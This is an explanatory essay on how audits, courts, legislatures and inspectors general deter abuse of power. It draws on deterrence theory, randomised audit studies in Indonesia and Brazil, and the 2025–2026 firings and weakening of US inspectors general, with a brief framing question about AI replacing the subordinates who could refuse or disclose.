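# How oversight institutions deter abuse of power, and how AI affects that deterrence

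## What does it take to deter an abuse of power?

Oversight institutions are bodies with a formal duty to examine and restrain others who hold power. National audit offices check how ministries spend money, courts review the acts of officials, legislatures question ministers, and boards of directors supervise chief executives. Civic mechanisms are checks that people exercise without such a duty, either from outside the oversight institutions or as staff acting on their own judgement. Journalists publish what they find, employees report their superiors, voters remove governments, crowds protest, and soldiers sometimes refuse orders.

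Disclosure and refusal can both end an abuse that has already begun. They can also deter one, since someone who expects others to discover an abuse and stop it may never start. How far that expectation restrains people at the top is an old question, which artificial intelligence has reopened because a leader with capable AI systems might not need many of the subordinates who could otherwise have disclosed the abuse or refused to take part.

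An abuse of power is the use of an office or a controlling position for ends, or by means, that its rules forbid. A mayor who steers a road contract to his brother abuses his power, as does a president who sends tax inspectors after her opponents or a chief executive who has engineers read the directors' mail. A harsh or foolish decision within the rules does not count. Nor does the definition cover a leader who controls the legislature, rewrites the rules and then stays within them. Democratic backsliding, the step-by-step weakening of elections, courts, press and other checks by an elected government, often happens this way. In a self-coup, by contrast, a leader who already holds office lawfully seizes extra powers illegally.

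Political scientists sort checks on power by direction. In an interview with the University of Virginia's Karsh Institute, Daniel Gingerich calls the hold voters have over rulers vertical accountability, and the hold one organ of government has over another horizontal accountability. The public integrity handbook of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies, instead distinguishes answerability, the obligation to inform, explain and justify, from enforcement, which is formal action against improper conduct. Many overseers can demand answers but do little else. An ombudsman investigates citizens' complaints about officials and makes recommendations. National auditors also report and recommend, and only some of them can hold an official financially liable. An administrative court, by contrast, can annul an unlawful act.

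The answer to an abuse of power has three stages: discovery, response and sanction. Discovery happens when someone able to act on the abuse learns of it. Response stops the abuser, for example through a court order that officials obey, a vote that cancels a decree, or a garrison that stays in its barracks. A critical report may lead to a response but is not one. Sanction is whatever the abuser suffers afterward, such as dismissal, prison or disgrace. A country may do well at one stage and badly at the next. *How Auditing Can Be Directed Against Corruption* (Seabra, 2018), a study of Brazil's federal audits of town governments, observes that even officials who fear detection have little reason to hold back if detection has no consequences. Auditors usually lack the police and prosecutorial powers needed to impose them.

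### Becker's model of expected punishment

The standard account of deterrence comes from an economist, Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*. He assumed that a person commits an offence if the utility he expects from it exceeds what he could get by putting his time and resources to another use. Let Y be the income from the offence (psychic income included), f the punishment in money terms, p the probability of conviction and U the person's utility function. The expected utility of offending is then

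EU = p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y)

Raising either p or f lowers it. So does anything that makes lawful life more rewarding, since the offender compares the two.

Suppose an official can pocket 50,000 by rigging a tender, with a 10 per cent chance of conviction and a fine of 400,000. The expected fine is 40,000, so he rigs the tender if he cares only about the average outcome. Doubling either the chance of conviction or the fine raises the expected fine to 80,000, which deters him. Raising the chance of conviction costs the state more, because it takes more investigators, prosecutors and judges, while raising the fine takes little more than a change in the law. If all offenders cared only about the average outcome, the cheapest policy would be to catch very few of them and punish those few severely.

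Becker saw two ways to avoid that conclusion. The first depends on the offender's attitude to risk. For an offender who likes risk, a given percentage increase in the probability of conviction deters more than the same percentage increase in the punishment, and the reverse is true for an offender who dislikes risk. The common belief among judges that certainty of conviction matters more than severity of punishment therefore implies, in Becker's framework, that offenders like risk. The second is that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the penalty is very high, so a harsher penalty can make conviction less likely. A parliament could plausibly do something similar, overlooking a president's offence rather than starting a process that ends in life imprisonment.

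### Certainty, speed and severity

Later research mostly supports the judges' view, with a refinement. Nagin reviewed the studies in *Deterrence* and concluded that the certainty of being caught deters, while the severity of the punishment matters much less. Drawing on his 2013 essay, the US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* calls the chance of being caught "vastly more effective" than even draconian punishment.

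The evidence suggests that longer sentences do fairly little to deter crime. Young people in Florida move from the juvenile courts to the harsher adult ones at eighteen, but a careful study found a drop in offending at that age too small to distinguish from zero. Tougher federal sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. California's third-strike law, which threatened 25 years or more, was associated with arrest rates about 20 per cent lower among people who already had two strikes, but its cost probably far exceeded the benefit. Policing gives better results. In a randomised experiment that roughly doubled patrols at crime hot spots, calls about crime fell by 6 to 13 per cent. Another trial found that people paid overdue court fines when the alternative was a short spell in jail that was both imminent and nearly certain. Nagin reads this trial as a reminder that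 a certain punishment deters only if it is also unpleasant, though it need not be draconian.

The certainty of punishment is the product of four probabilities: apprehension, prosecution given apprehension, conviction given prosecution, and sanction given conviction. If each were one half, one offence in sixteen would end in a sanction. Nagin points out that nearly all the evidence concerns apprehension. He suggests that apprehension might matter so much because arrest alone can bring censure from family and friends and a loss of standing, whatever a court later decides. This reasoning also applies well to people whose careers depend on their reputation, such as a minister who can lose her career on the day a newspaper publishes documents exposing her misconduct.

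Nagin's distinction between two roles of the police also applies to oversight. Officers catch offenders after the fact, and they act as sentinels, whose presence keeps people from trying. Nagin thinks most of the deterrence comes from the sentinel role. An auditor who sits in on the award of contracts presumably works in the same way. This makes her hard to evaluate, because an auditor who finds no cases may be ineffective or may be deterring every attempt.

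It is less clear how much of this applies to powerful people. The studies are overwhelmingly about burglary, robbery, drugs and guns. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, street robbery rose sharply, but fraud rose much less. An official's abuse of power usually resembles fraud, because it happens in offices, where patrols don't see it, and leaves traces in documents. Officials may also differ from burglars in their attitudes to risk. A cautious career administrator may dread a small chance of ruin, in which case, by Becker's reasoning, the severity of punishment would deter him more than it would a burglar. People who have fought their way to the top of a state may be more willing to take risks. Studies of audits, including several of the Brazilian programme, give more direct evidence about officials and suggest that the risk of detection restrains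 them.

Researchers disagree about how much the speed of punishment deters. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, ranks speed second, behind likelihood and ahead of severity, and adds that people's estimates of risk often, but not always, shape rule-breaking. Nagin is more doubtful, because speed is hard to measure and its effect is ambiguous even in theory, since a person facing prison may want to get it over with. The OECD worries that slow decisions by oversight bodies create a sense of impunity. This psychological claim seems reasonable. In a power grab, speed matters for a more mechanical reason, because slow overseers may have no power left by the time they act.

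A reform can reduce abuse of power through deterrence, incapacitation or selection. Deterrence changes the conduct of people who could still offend and choose not to. Incapacitation, a term from criminology, removes the ability to offend. For example, a corrupt governor who goes to prison no longer has a treasury to steal from. Its political form is removal from office. Selection occurs when voters read an investigation's findings and elect someone more honest. Corruption statistics often don't show which of these caused a decline, so a fall in abuse after a reform may not be due to deterrence. The three also fail in different circumstances. Removal comes only after some of the damage is done. Selection depends on traits that voters or directors can see in advance, and some people change once they hold power.

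### When success brings impunity

Legal penalties for seizing control of a state, however severe, threaten only those who fail, because anyone who succeeds will command the police, the prosecutors and perhaps the courts. A burglar, by contrast, still faces the same police after a successful burglary.

People in high office can also put pressure on their overseers in ways that a burglar can't. "It's hard to keep someone honest when that someone can fire you," the law professor Michael Gilbert told the Karsh Institute. Seabra expects the pressure to grow as the overseer becomes more successful, since an audit office that never finds anything doesn't threaten anyone. If the pressure works, the overseer is captured, meaning that the people it should oversee control it.

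A great deal then depends on timing. The following model is an illustration with invented numbers, and its results are not estimates of anything. It has three quantities:

- The detection rate, d, is the chance per month that someone able to act on an abuse still under way discovers it.
- The response time, R, runs from discovery to a step that actually stops the abuser.
- The consolidation time, T, runs from the start of a power grab until nobody can remove or punish the person any longer.

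To stop the grab, discovery has to come early enough to leave R months before T runs out, which means within the first T − R months. If the rate of discovery stays constant, the chance that the plan remains hidden for t months is e^(−dt). The chance of stopping it is therefore

P = 1 − e^(−d(T − R)) if T is greater than R, and P = 0 otherwise.

Let S be the sanction for failure and G the gain from success, in the same units. Unlike Becker's thief, who has the proceeds whether or not a court convicts him, a usurper who fails gets nothing and suffers S. A person who places no value on holding office lawfully will hold back when the expected sanction, P × S, exceeds the expected gain, (1 − P) × G. The sanction must therefore be larger than G × (1 − P)/P.

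In the baseline case, d = 0.1, which means discovery takes ten months on average, and R = 6 months. For each of three consolidation times, the table gives the chance of stopping the grab, then the smallest sanction that deters it, as a multiple of the gain. The last two columns each change one assumption.

| Consolidation time | d = 0.1, R = 6 | Detection rate doubled | Response time halved |
|---|---|---|---|
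| 36 months | 95%; 0.05 | 99.8%; 0.002 | 96%; 0.04 |
| 12 months | 45%; 1.2 | 70%; 0.4 | 59%; 0.7 |
| 6 months | 0%; no sanction suffices | 0%; no sanction suffices | 26%; 2.9 |

When consolidating power takes three years, even slow overseers stop nearly every attempt, and a sanction worth a twentieth of the prize is enough to deter one. At one year, the sanction has to exceed the prize, which is hard to achieve when the prize is control of a country. At six months, the threat of a sanction does not deter. Better detection doesn't help in the bottom row because consolidation takes no longer than the response. Even an overseer who learns of the plan on its first day is too late, so only a faster response or an obstacle that slows the grab makes a difference. In the middle row, doubling the detection rate helps more than halving the response time.

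The constant rate of discovery is the least realistic assumption. A plot becomes easier to discover as more people join it. Everyone knows about a self-coup within minutes, so the outcome depends on whether others respond before the leader consolidates power, as they did in South Korea in December 2024, when parliament voted down a martial-law decree within hours. Backsliding is also mostly visible, but people disagree for years about whether it is an abuse. That disagreement delays the response, so a long consolidation time offers less protection than the top row suggests.

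The model also treats punishment as certain once the abuser is stopped. If only half of failed usurpers are punished, the prescribed sanction has to be twice as large to deter as well. And the P in the inequality is the leader's own estimate, which flatterers may push well below the true value.

### Punishing former leaders

So far, lawful office has counted for zero in the person's calculation. Becker's offender compared the offence with his best alternative, and that alternative varies enormously among leaders. Its value, V, is what a leader can expect if he obeys the rules, serves out his term and leaves when he must. He holds back when P × S + V exceeds (1 − P) × G. In the one-year case, the sanction had to be 1.2 times the gain. The required sanction falls to about 0.1 times the gain if a lawful future is worth half the gain, and rises to 2.3 times if leaving office means a loss equal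 to half the gain.

Real differences in V are at least that large. Democratic Audit's *It's distasteful* (2016), which argues for letting despots leave safely, notes that Bill and Hillary Clinton earned $140 million from speeches between 2007 and 2015. By contrast, of the rulers in sub-Saharan Africa who lost power after the Cold War, 23 per cent went into forced exile, around 8 per cent went to jail and 5 per cent died at the hands of others. The manner of leaving matters even more than the region. In *Which Way Out?*, Goemans (2008) found that about 8 per cent of leaders who lost office through their country's regular procedures suffered exile, jail or death, against 80 per cent of those who lost it irregularly, mostly through coups and revolts. The data behind these figures, described in *Introducing Archigos* by Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, cover 188 countries from 1875 to 2004 but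 follow each leader for only one year after losing office, so they miss later prosecutions.

Leaders' fear of what will happen to them after they lose office can change what they do while they hold it. In earlier work, Goemans argued that German and Russian leaders kept fighting the First World War after realising they were losing, because of what they expected to happen to them personally once out of power. *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (Debs and Goemans, 2010) presents a formal model in which leaders concede more readily when losing office would be less punishing, and reports that the model successfully predicts which kinds of non-democratic regime go to war.

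The same logic can make severe punishment backfire at home. Consider a leader who has already committed crimes and would receive the same sentence S whether he left quietly or tried to stay and failed. If he leaves, he receives S for certain, but if he tries to stay, he receives S only if he fails and gains G if he succeeds. The advantage of trying is (1 − P) × (G + S), which is positive whenever he has any chance of success. This advantage grows with S, so threatening him with a harsher sentence for his old crimes gives him more reason to hold on.

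The best evidence that this happens comes from the political scientist Daniel Krcmaric, who studied what embattled rulers do when exile stops being safe. Rulers could once live comfortably in exile, as Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines did in Hawaii, Jean-Claude Duvalier of Haiti on the French Riviera, and Idi Amin of Uganda in Saudi Arabia. Then in 1998 governments agreed to create the International Criminal Court, and British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, the former ruler of Chile, in London. *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Krcmaric 2018) found that rulers culpable for atrocities used to flee abroad at virtually the same rate as other rulers, but are now about six times less likely to flee. *The Justice Dilemma* (Krcmaric 2015) found that civil conflicts since 1998 have lasted significantly longer when a culpable leader is in power, and found no such relationship before then.

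The same threat may have prevented atrocities. Leaders who want to keep exile available have a reason to avoid becoming culpable, and Krcmaric estimates that leaders have been about five times less likely to commit mass atrocities after 1998 than before. *Leaders, exile, and the dilemmas of international justice*, his summary for general readers on OpenGlobalRights, describes deterrence and prolonged conflict as possibly "two sides of the same coin". The finding on exile is stronger because it compares culpable leaders with others in the same years, while the atrocity estimate compares two periods between which much besides international law changed. Both findings concern mass killing and civil war. A president who fears a corruption trial at home faces a similar choice, but the size of the effect could be quite different.

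If a guilty ruler will fight to avoid prison, offering him a safe exit into exile may lead to fewer deaths than insisting on a trial. Exile has been the second most common fate of former leaders over the past 140 years, according to Krcmaric's *I'll Be Back?*. Part of its appeal is that it puts the ruler out of his successors' reach. They can promise him immunity at home, but he knows that nothing prevents them from changing their minds once he has handed over the army. Some autocrats have instead protected themselves at home by imposing their own constitution on the new democracy. *Dealing with Dictators* (Albertus and Menaldo 2014) shows that outgoing dictators who managed this were less likely to suffer severe punishment, though it meant that the democracy began under rules its former dictator chose.

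Goemans and colleagues report another pattern that seems to favour leniency. Among the transitions to democracy of the late twentieth century, those in which the old autocrat was punished were more likely to fail. They describe the pattern without fully analysing its causes, and it could easily have an explanation other than the punishment. Autocrats suffer most after violent falls, and a violent fall is a poor start for a democracy whatever happens to the autocrat.

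An amnesty makes it safer for an offender to leave office, but it also lowers the sanction expected by leaders who have not yet offended. Making leniency depend on how a leader leaves can partly separate these two effects. A pension, bodyguards and a respected place in public life for anyone who leaves on time raise V for every leader, and a heavy sentence for trying to stay illegally keeps S high. Established democracies already do roughly this. It works less well for a leader who has broken the law in office and knows that prosecutors will look into it once he is gone. Getting him out peacefully may require forgiving the earlier offence, and later leaders will take that precedent into account before they commit their own.

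## Do audits reduce corruption?

Researchers can use audits to test deterrence directly on officials. But auditors normally go where they expect trouble, so the places they visit may look more corrupt than others even if the audits reduce corruption. In Indonesia and Brazil, audits were assigned at random, which removes this problem.

### Village roads in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) studied 608 villages in Java that were about to surface a dirt road with money from a national programme, typically around $8,900. After the money was awarded but before work began, village officials in randomly chosen subdistricts learned that the central government's audit agency would certainly audit their project, compared with the usual chance of about 4 per cent. The auditors would also read out their findings at an open village meeting.

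Olken measured theft independently of the auditors. His engineers dug samples out of each finished road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, and his surveyors asked about local prices and wages. He then compared the estimated cost with the village's accounts. Since some sand always blows off the truck, he also built four short test roads, where he knew nobody had stolen anything, to find out how much loss is normal.

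About 19 per cent of the money was missing in villages that expected an audit, compared with about 28 per cent in the others, so the threat cut theft by nearly a third. Villages reported prices honestly but stole by claiming rock and labour that never went into the road. When Olken compares villages only within the groups in which he randomly assigned audits, the estimated reduction for roads alone falls to 4.8 percentage points and is no longer statistically significant. It stays at about nine points when he includes culverts and retaining walls. Each audit cost about $335 and prevented about $468 of theft.

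The reduction in corruption seems to have come from the threat of an audit. The engineers took their measurements before the final audits, and villages that auditors had already visited during construction did no better than villages still waiting for a first visit.

A fifth of the money still disappeared when an audit was certain because the chance of conviction, which also matters in Becker's model, remained low. The auditors found something wrong in 90 per cent of villages, but mostly breaches of procedure, such as badly kept expenditure ledgers or tenders handled by word of mouth, which give a prosecutor little basis for a case. Village heads who faced re-election within two years had more to lose, and in their villages the estimated share of missing money fell to about 6 per cent.

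Olken also tested whether villagers could do the monitoring themselves. Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend a meeting uninvited, so in some villages he had 300 or 500 invitations distributed to the meetings where project officials account for the money. Attendance rose by about 40 per cent, but overall theft hardly changed. Theft of wages fell by 14 to 22 percentage points, apparently because labourers came to defend their own pay. Nobody had a similar personal stake in how thick the gravel was. In other villages, the invitations came with an anonymous comment form. The forms reduced theft only where schools distributed them. Where neighbourhood heads distributed them, they seem to have given the forms to people who already approved of the project.

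### Brazil's audit lottery

Brazil ran a much larger programme. Starting in 2003, the federal Comptroller-General's office chose municipalities by public lottery and sent ten to fifteen auditors to each one to check how it had spent federal money. The office published the findings and sent them to prosecutors and the local council. In São Francisco do Conde, Bahia, the auditors found that the town had paid five million reais for a nine-kilometre road that should have cost about one million. The contractor had no experience in construction and had given the mayor's family an apartment.

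*Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan, 2008) examines whether voters punish the corruption that audits reveal. It covers 373 municipalities whose mayors could run again in 2004, and compares those audited before the election with those audited afterwards. On average, the early audits made no significant difference, because their effect depended on what the auditors found. An audit before the vote lowered the mayor's chance of re-election by 7 percentage points if it reported two violations, and by almost 14 if it reported three. In towns with a local radio station to spread the news, two violations lowered the mayor's chance by 11 points, while a clean report raised it by 17. Voters had apparently assumed some corruption and reacted when the audit showed more or less than they expected.

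Only the date of each audit was random in this comparison. Towns with more corruption or with a radio station may have differed from other towns in ways that explain part of the pattern, although the results held up when Ferraz and Finan controlled for education, population and political competition.

In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) compared municipalities that the lottery had drawn before with those drawn for the first time. Previously audited municipalities had 8 per cent less corruption, and subsequent legal action was 20 per cent more likely. The study measured corruption by the number of irregular acts, not the money lost through them.

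The estimate of 8 per cent is probably too low, because mayors in the comparison group also knew about the programme. Avis and colleagues estimate that in towns with an AM radio station, each audit of a neighbouring municipality reduced corruption by a further 7.5 per cent. They found no such effect in towns without local media. When police arrested the mayor of Satubinha in 2010 after an audit, the radio announced it. A political blog reported that the mayor of nearby São Bento was then seen leaving in a small plane.

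Zamboni and Litschig (2018) studied an announced increase in the risk of an audit. In May 2009 the Comptroller-General's office told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them, chosen by lot, in a year's time. This raised the risk for each by about 20 percentage points. Avis and colleagues summarise an earlier version of the study, in which the share of procurements involving waste or corruption fell by about 20 per cent. In Olken's study, an increase of 96 points cut theft by 30 per cent. The two studies measure different things in different countries, but their results fit Olken's suspicion that the first increases in audit risk deter most. If he is right, auditing a quarter or half of all projects could be better value than auditing every one.

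### Deterrence or removal?

Corruption in Brazil could have fallen because mayors behaved better, or because voters replaced them with more honest ones. Avis and colleagues separate these explanations by looking at groups where only one is possible.

Some mayors were audited twice in a single term. At the second audit, corruption was 12.7 per cent lower than in municipalities without an earlier audit. Because there was no election between the two audits, this difference must come from changed behaviour rather than voters replacing mayors. Among re-elected mayors, those with an earlier audit were 14.9 per cent less corrupt than the rest. Subtracting 12.7 from 14.9 leaves about 2 percentage points as the effect of voters choosing better mayors, although the margin of error is wide enough to include an effect of 15 points.

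Brazilian mayors may serve only two consecutive terms, so second-term mayors have less reason to care what voters think. If audits reduced corruption because mayors feared the voters, second-term mayors should have responded less than first-term mayors did. Avis and colleagues found no significant difference, which suggests that mayors feared prosecution or disgrace instead. Among new mayors who replaced a mayor finishing a second term, those whose predecessor had been audited were about 12 per cent less corrupt. This reduction is no larger than changed behaviour alone would produce, so audits probably did not attract more honest candidates.

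The subtractions are only valid if the effects add up and have the same size in every group. Avis and colleagues therefore also estimated a formal model. In it, a mayor in his last term decides how much to steal, e. The probability of legal action against him is (γ₀ + γ₁q) × e, where q is the chance of an audit as he sees it, γ₀ is the risk that exists without audits and γ₁ is what an audit adds. Legal action costs him b₀ + b₁e. The amount that serves him best is

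e = [1 − b₀(γ₀ + γ₁q)] / [2b₁(γ₀ + γ₁q)]

which falls as q rises. He is close to Becker's offender, except that his risk of punishment grows with the size of the theft. A first-term mayor also has a second term to lose. The estimates imply that an audit raises the average mayor's chance of legal action during a term from about 10 to 12 per cent.

Avis and colleagues used their fitted model to estimate theft if audits had no effect on prosecution, and then if audits gave voters no information. They attribute 72 per cent of the reduction to fear of legal consequences, 28 per cent to fear of the voters and less than 1 per cent to the replacement of mayors. The last figure is small partly because few municipalities in the sample had a re-elected mayor who had faced an audit before the vote. In those municipalities, better selection of mayors reduced corruption by 2.4 per cent.

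The model also predicts that raising the penalty by a tenth would reduce theft by almost a tenth. This prediction deserves less weight because nobody varied the penalties and the researchers assumed their size. It therefore depends more on the model's equation than on evidence of how mayors behave.

### Why the effect faded in Puerto Rico

Puerto Rico has routinely audited its municipalities and published the reports since the 1950s (Bobonis and Cámara Fuertes, 2009, *Does Exposing Corrupt Politicians Reduce Corruption?*). Some reports appear shortly before an election and others after it. *Monitoring Corruptible Politicians* (Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe, 2016) found considerably less corruption where the audit came before the vote. Avis and colleagues put the reduction at 67 per cent, far larger than any found in Brazil. But by the next audit, the municipalities audited before the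 vote were no less corrupt than the others, even though their mayors had won re-election more often.

Bobonis and colleagues' explanation is that voters had chosen "responsive but corruptible politicians". A mayor willing to steal has good reason to hold back when voters will see the audit report before the election, because a clean report helps him win and he can steal later.

The effect may have lasted longer in Brazil because mayors could not tell when the auditors would come. The federal government held as many as seven audit lotteries in some years and only one in others. An agency that chose its targets by predicted risk, perhaps with machine learning, might catch more theft per visit, but mayors who could guess their risk scores would be less uncertain about when to expect an audit.

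The effect on neighbours also differs between the two places. In Puerto Rico, according to *Externalities in Politicians Malfeasance* (2023), mayors became more corrupt when audits made the surrounding municipalities cleaner. Reported corruption was 51 per cent higher where two-thirds of the neighbours had a timely audit. In another draft of the paper the increase is 30 per cent, so its size is uncertain, but the result suggests that audits do not always deter corruption in neighbouring municipalities.

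### When audits work

J-PAL's *Increasing accountability and reducing corruption through government audits* (2020) reviews 21 evaluations, 20 of them randomised. J-PAL is a research network that runs and promotes randomised trials. Many of the evaluations concern tax or pollution audits of firms and citizens, so only some of the 21 provide evidence on public officials. The review concludes that audits usually help, and that they help more when punishment is credible, the results reach the public in time to matter and auditors have reason to be truthful.

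Evidence from Brazil suggests fairly consistently that audits work better when the people responsible can be punished. Audits reduced corruption more in municipalities where a court had jurisdiction, and the increase in legal action that Avis and colleagues found came largely from places with a judicial district. The announced audits of 2009 improved procurement, where investigators could establish who had rigged a tender, but did not improve the quality of health services. J-PAL's explanation is that the authorities could not identify and punish whoever was responsible for poor care.

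Evidence from the Puerto Rican reports and the Brazilian radio stations suggests that publicity matters most shortly before an election. J-PAL also cites a Mexican study in which audits had more effect where local radio publicised the findings. Such exposure depends on independent media and on an election that the official could lose.

The clearest evidence on auditors' own incentives comes from India, where factories used to hire and pay the firms that measured their pollution. The audits often contained falsified information. After a reform made the auditors independent of the factories, their reports became more accurate and the factories polluted less. Rewarding inspectors for results is riskier. Pakistani tax inspectors who received a share of the extra revenue they collected brought in much more revenue, but they also took more in bribes because they could now demand larger ones to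 overlook tax owed.

Indonesia's audits paid for themselves even though the audit agency had a reputation for corruption. Olken warns that this might not last, because the auditors in his study came for a single project, and over several years villagers could form relationships with them that make bribery easier. He suggests rotating the auditors.

### Displacement and over-caution

An official who expects an audit may steal in ways that auditors don't check. In the villages Olken studied, auditors examined accounts and roads but not who worked on the project. Relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the project in audited villages than in unaudited ones, where on average about 30 per cent of households had such work. Favouritism seems a likelier explanation than relatives being better workers, because villagers with many other social ties gained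 no similar advantage and relatives of village officials tended to get the better-paid jobs.

Avis and colleagues found no evidence that audits in Brazil shifted corruption into other forms or sectors. An earlier audit did not change the mix of embezzlement, rigged procurement and inflated invoices, and municipalities did not move spending away from the sectors where auditors most often found corruption. When auditors returned to a municipality, they found no less corruption in the sectors they had examined before than in others. But this evidence comes from the auditors' reports and published budgets. The federal auditors examined only federal money, so a mayor who began stealing from local taxes instead could have escaped notice.

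Audits can also make honest officials too cautious. If most findings concern faulty procedure, as in Indonesia, an official can protect himself by perfecting the paperwork or putting off spending. Brazilian mayors seem to cut total spending after the lottery selects them for audit, and the cut is larger if they can run again. It is hard to say how much of this is excessive caution, since a mayor who stops padding contracts also spends less. Avis and colleagues found no fall in mismanagement, so any extra care the mayors took did not improve ordinary administration. In Olken's study, by contrast, villages that expected an audit seem to have put more materials and labour into their roads, though that estimate is imprecise.

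### From stealing money to seizing power

Central government agencies audited the officials in these studies, who were village heads in Java and mayors in Brazil and could not abolish the auditor. A head of government may be able to cut the audit office's budget or dismiss the watchdog who is investigating him. The studies therefore probably overstate how much the same audits would deter a head of government.

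Audits can also come too late to deter someone from seizing power. Brazilian auditors examined spending from the previous three or four years, which is soon enough to deter theft because the courts can still punish the thief. But someone who could consolidate power in a year would have little to fear from such an audit unless it happened to find his preparations, such as unexplained payments to a security firm.

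Cutting theft by 8 or even 30 per cent is worth the money, because each theft prevented saves something. But if audits reduced attempts to seize power by the same percentage, most attempts would still go ahead, and a single success could end the audits.

Some of the findings probably carry over to officials who try to hold on to power. Officials changed their behaviour because of audits that had not yet happened, and Brazilian mayors did so even when they could not run again. An ambitious minister or agency head who remains within reach of the law might respond similarly, at least where their plans require spending that leaves records. But many steps towards holding on to power leave no suspicious financial records. The Indonesian officials gave more jobs to relatives while their accounts improved, and a leader who fills the police or the electoral commission with loyal people could also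 pass a financial audit.

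## When do inspectors general, legislatures and courts restrain a government that resists them?

President Trump has come into conflict with many US oversight institutions since he returned to office in January 2025. These conflicts provide detailed recent evidence of what happens when a government can dismiss its overseers or cut their budgets.

| | Inspectors general | Congress | Federal courts |
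|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them | The president, with Senate consent, at the largest agencies; mostly agency heads elsewhere | Voters | The president, with Senate consent |
| Who funds them | Congress votes the money; the White House budget office releases it | Congress | Congress |
| Who can dismiss them | The president or agency head, after notifying Congress | Voters, or two-thirds of a member's own chamber | Congress, by impeachment and conviction |
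| What they can compel | Agency records and outsiders' documents, but seldom testimony | Documents and testimony | Documents, testimony and conduct |
| Who enforces their findings | Agency heads and prosecutors | Prosecutors and courts, or Congress by withholding money and votes | Judges, with the help of US marshals |

Prosecutors and marshals work for the executive branch, so a government that resists can stall much of the enforcement in the bottom row. Congress and the courts can partly make up for this because, unlike inspectors general, they control things the government needs. The government cannot spend without appropriations, fill its top posts permanently without Senate votes, or convict anyone without a court.

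### Inspectors general

An inspector general runs an audit and investigation office inside a government agency. Congress created the system in 1978, after Watergate. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research institute, counts more than 70 inspectors general established by statute, of whom the president appoints 36. Agency officials are not allowed to stop an inspector general from opening an investigation. Nobody is legally required to act on inspectors general's findings, though an agency must respond formally to each audit finding. The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute.

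According to the Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026), inspectors general's investigators at just four departments reported 189 convictions and $155 million saved or recovered in half of fiscal year 2024. Much of that work probably concerned contractors and benefit fraud, so we can infer little from it about how well inspectors general restrain the people who run a department.

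On 24 January 2025 Trump fired 17 inspectors general, including those of all but two cabinet departments. Each received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*. Congress had tightened the rules for removing inspectors general in 2022, after Trump's first-term dismissals, according to Law & Crime, a legal news site. A president must now give Congress 30 days' notice and "detailed and case-specific reasons", so legislators have time to object before the inspector general has to leave. Trump gave neither notice nor specific reasons.

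Eight of the 17 fired inspectors general sued in February 2025. Judge Ana Reyes refused their request for immediate reinstatement after a ten-minute hearing, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. In September, eight months after the firings, she ruled that Trump had broken the law but again declined to reinstate them. Plaintiffs seeking reinstatement must show irreparable harm, and she found that losing 30 days of work did not qualify, according to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025). FEDmanager's *Federal Judge Rules President Trump Violated Law in Firing Inspectors General* reports that she also said Trump could fire them again after giving notice and a rationale.

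The 2022 amendment therefore did little to deter. It set out a procedure but no penalty for ignoring it, and the most the plaintiffs could expect to recover was about a month in office. The harm test also concerns harm to the plaintiffs, while most of the harm from an investigation that stalls because its head has gone falls on other people.

### Replacing the watchdogs

A president who can choose replacement inspectors general may not need to abolish their offices. *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*, an August 2026 investigation by the Washington news outlet NOTUS, describes the conduct of several of the new inspectors general. Cheryl Mason was senior adviser to the secretary of veterans affairs before Trump made her that department's inspector general. She ended the office's early public alerts about urgent problems after the secretary's staff complained that they were a distraction. Drafts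 that NOTUS obtained show that she also cut passages on the effects of losing primary care doctors. At the Labor Department, the new inspector general fired the official leading an investigation into the labor secretary, his former colleague in Congress. The secretary has since resigned, but the findings were still unpublished when the article appeared.

Much of this account comes from anonymous employees, some of whom may resent their new bosses. But Mason confirmed that she had dropped the alerts and no longer briefs Congress before reports are published. She said that she passes on the secretary's concerns but makes the final decisions, and that the deleted passages were outside the report's scope. She also said that her work is "not about 'gotcha'". An acting inspector general at the housing department told staff that independence was meant to reduce friction with the secretary. The White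 House said that Trump was "restoring integrity and transparency".

The Partnership for Public Service found that cabinet departments' inspectors general are also issuing fewer reports. In the first half of fiscal year 2026, they issued on average 15 per cent fewer audit reports and 25 per cent fewer investigative reports than in 2020–2024. Their offices had 19 per cent fewer staff than in December 2024. The three offices that lost the largest shares of their staff, at the Treasury, Education and Housing, also had the steepest falls in investigative reports, between 54 and 59 per cent. These figures don't measure the importance of the reports, and a 43-day government shutdown during that half-year may account for part of the drop.

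The Partnership for Public Service's earlier analysis, *Weakening the watchdogs*, found that Congress had not let funding for inspectors general's offices fall on average since fiscal 2024, despite requests for cuts. Staff numbers still fell. The White House budget office can also withhold money that is already available. According to CREW's *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant*, the budget office refused to release fiscal 2026 funds to the council that trains inspectors general and publishes their reports, although the council had money in its account. CREW, a watchdog group critical of the administration, calls this unlawful.

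The Justice Department matters most here because other overseers rely on it to prosecute. Its two internal watchdogs are an inspector general and the Office of Professional Responsibility, which investigates the department's lawyers. In August 2026, Reuters' *At Trump's DOJ, watchdogs gutted as misconduct complaints soar* reported that the inspector general's office had lost 99 people, about 17 per cent of its staff, and that the Office of Professional Responsibility had shrunk from 29 employees to 16. Many of those who left took buyouts or retired, and the administration fired the director of the Office of Professional Responsibility.

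In fiscal 2025 the Office of Professional Responsibility received 1,666 complaints, the most since 2005, and opened seven investigations, down from an average of more than 18 a year over the past decade. The office always rejects most complaints, often for lack of evidence, so the drop in investigations matters more than the low share of complaints investigated. A former official told Reuters that the inspector general's office had also begun to avoid "the high-profile stuff". Spokespeople for the department and its inspector general denied that either office was avoiding difficult cases.

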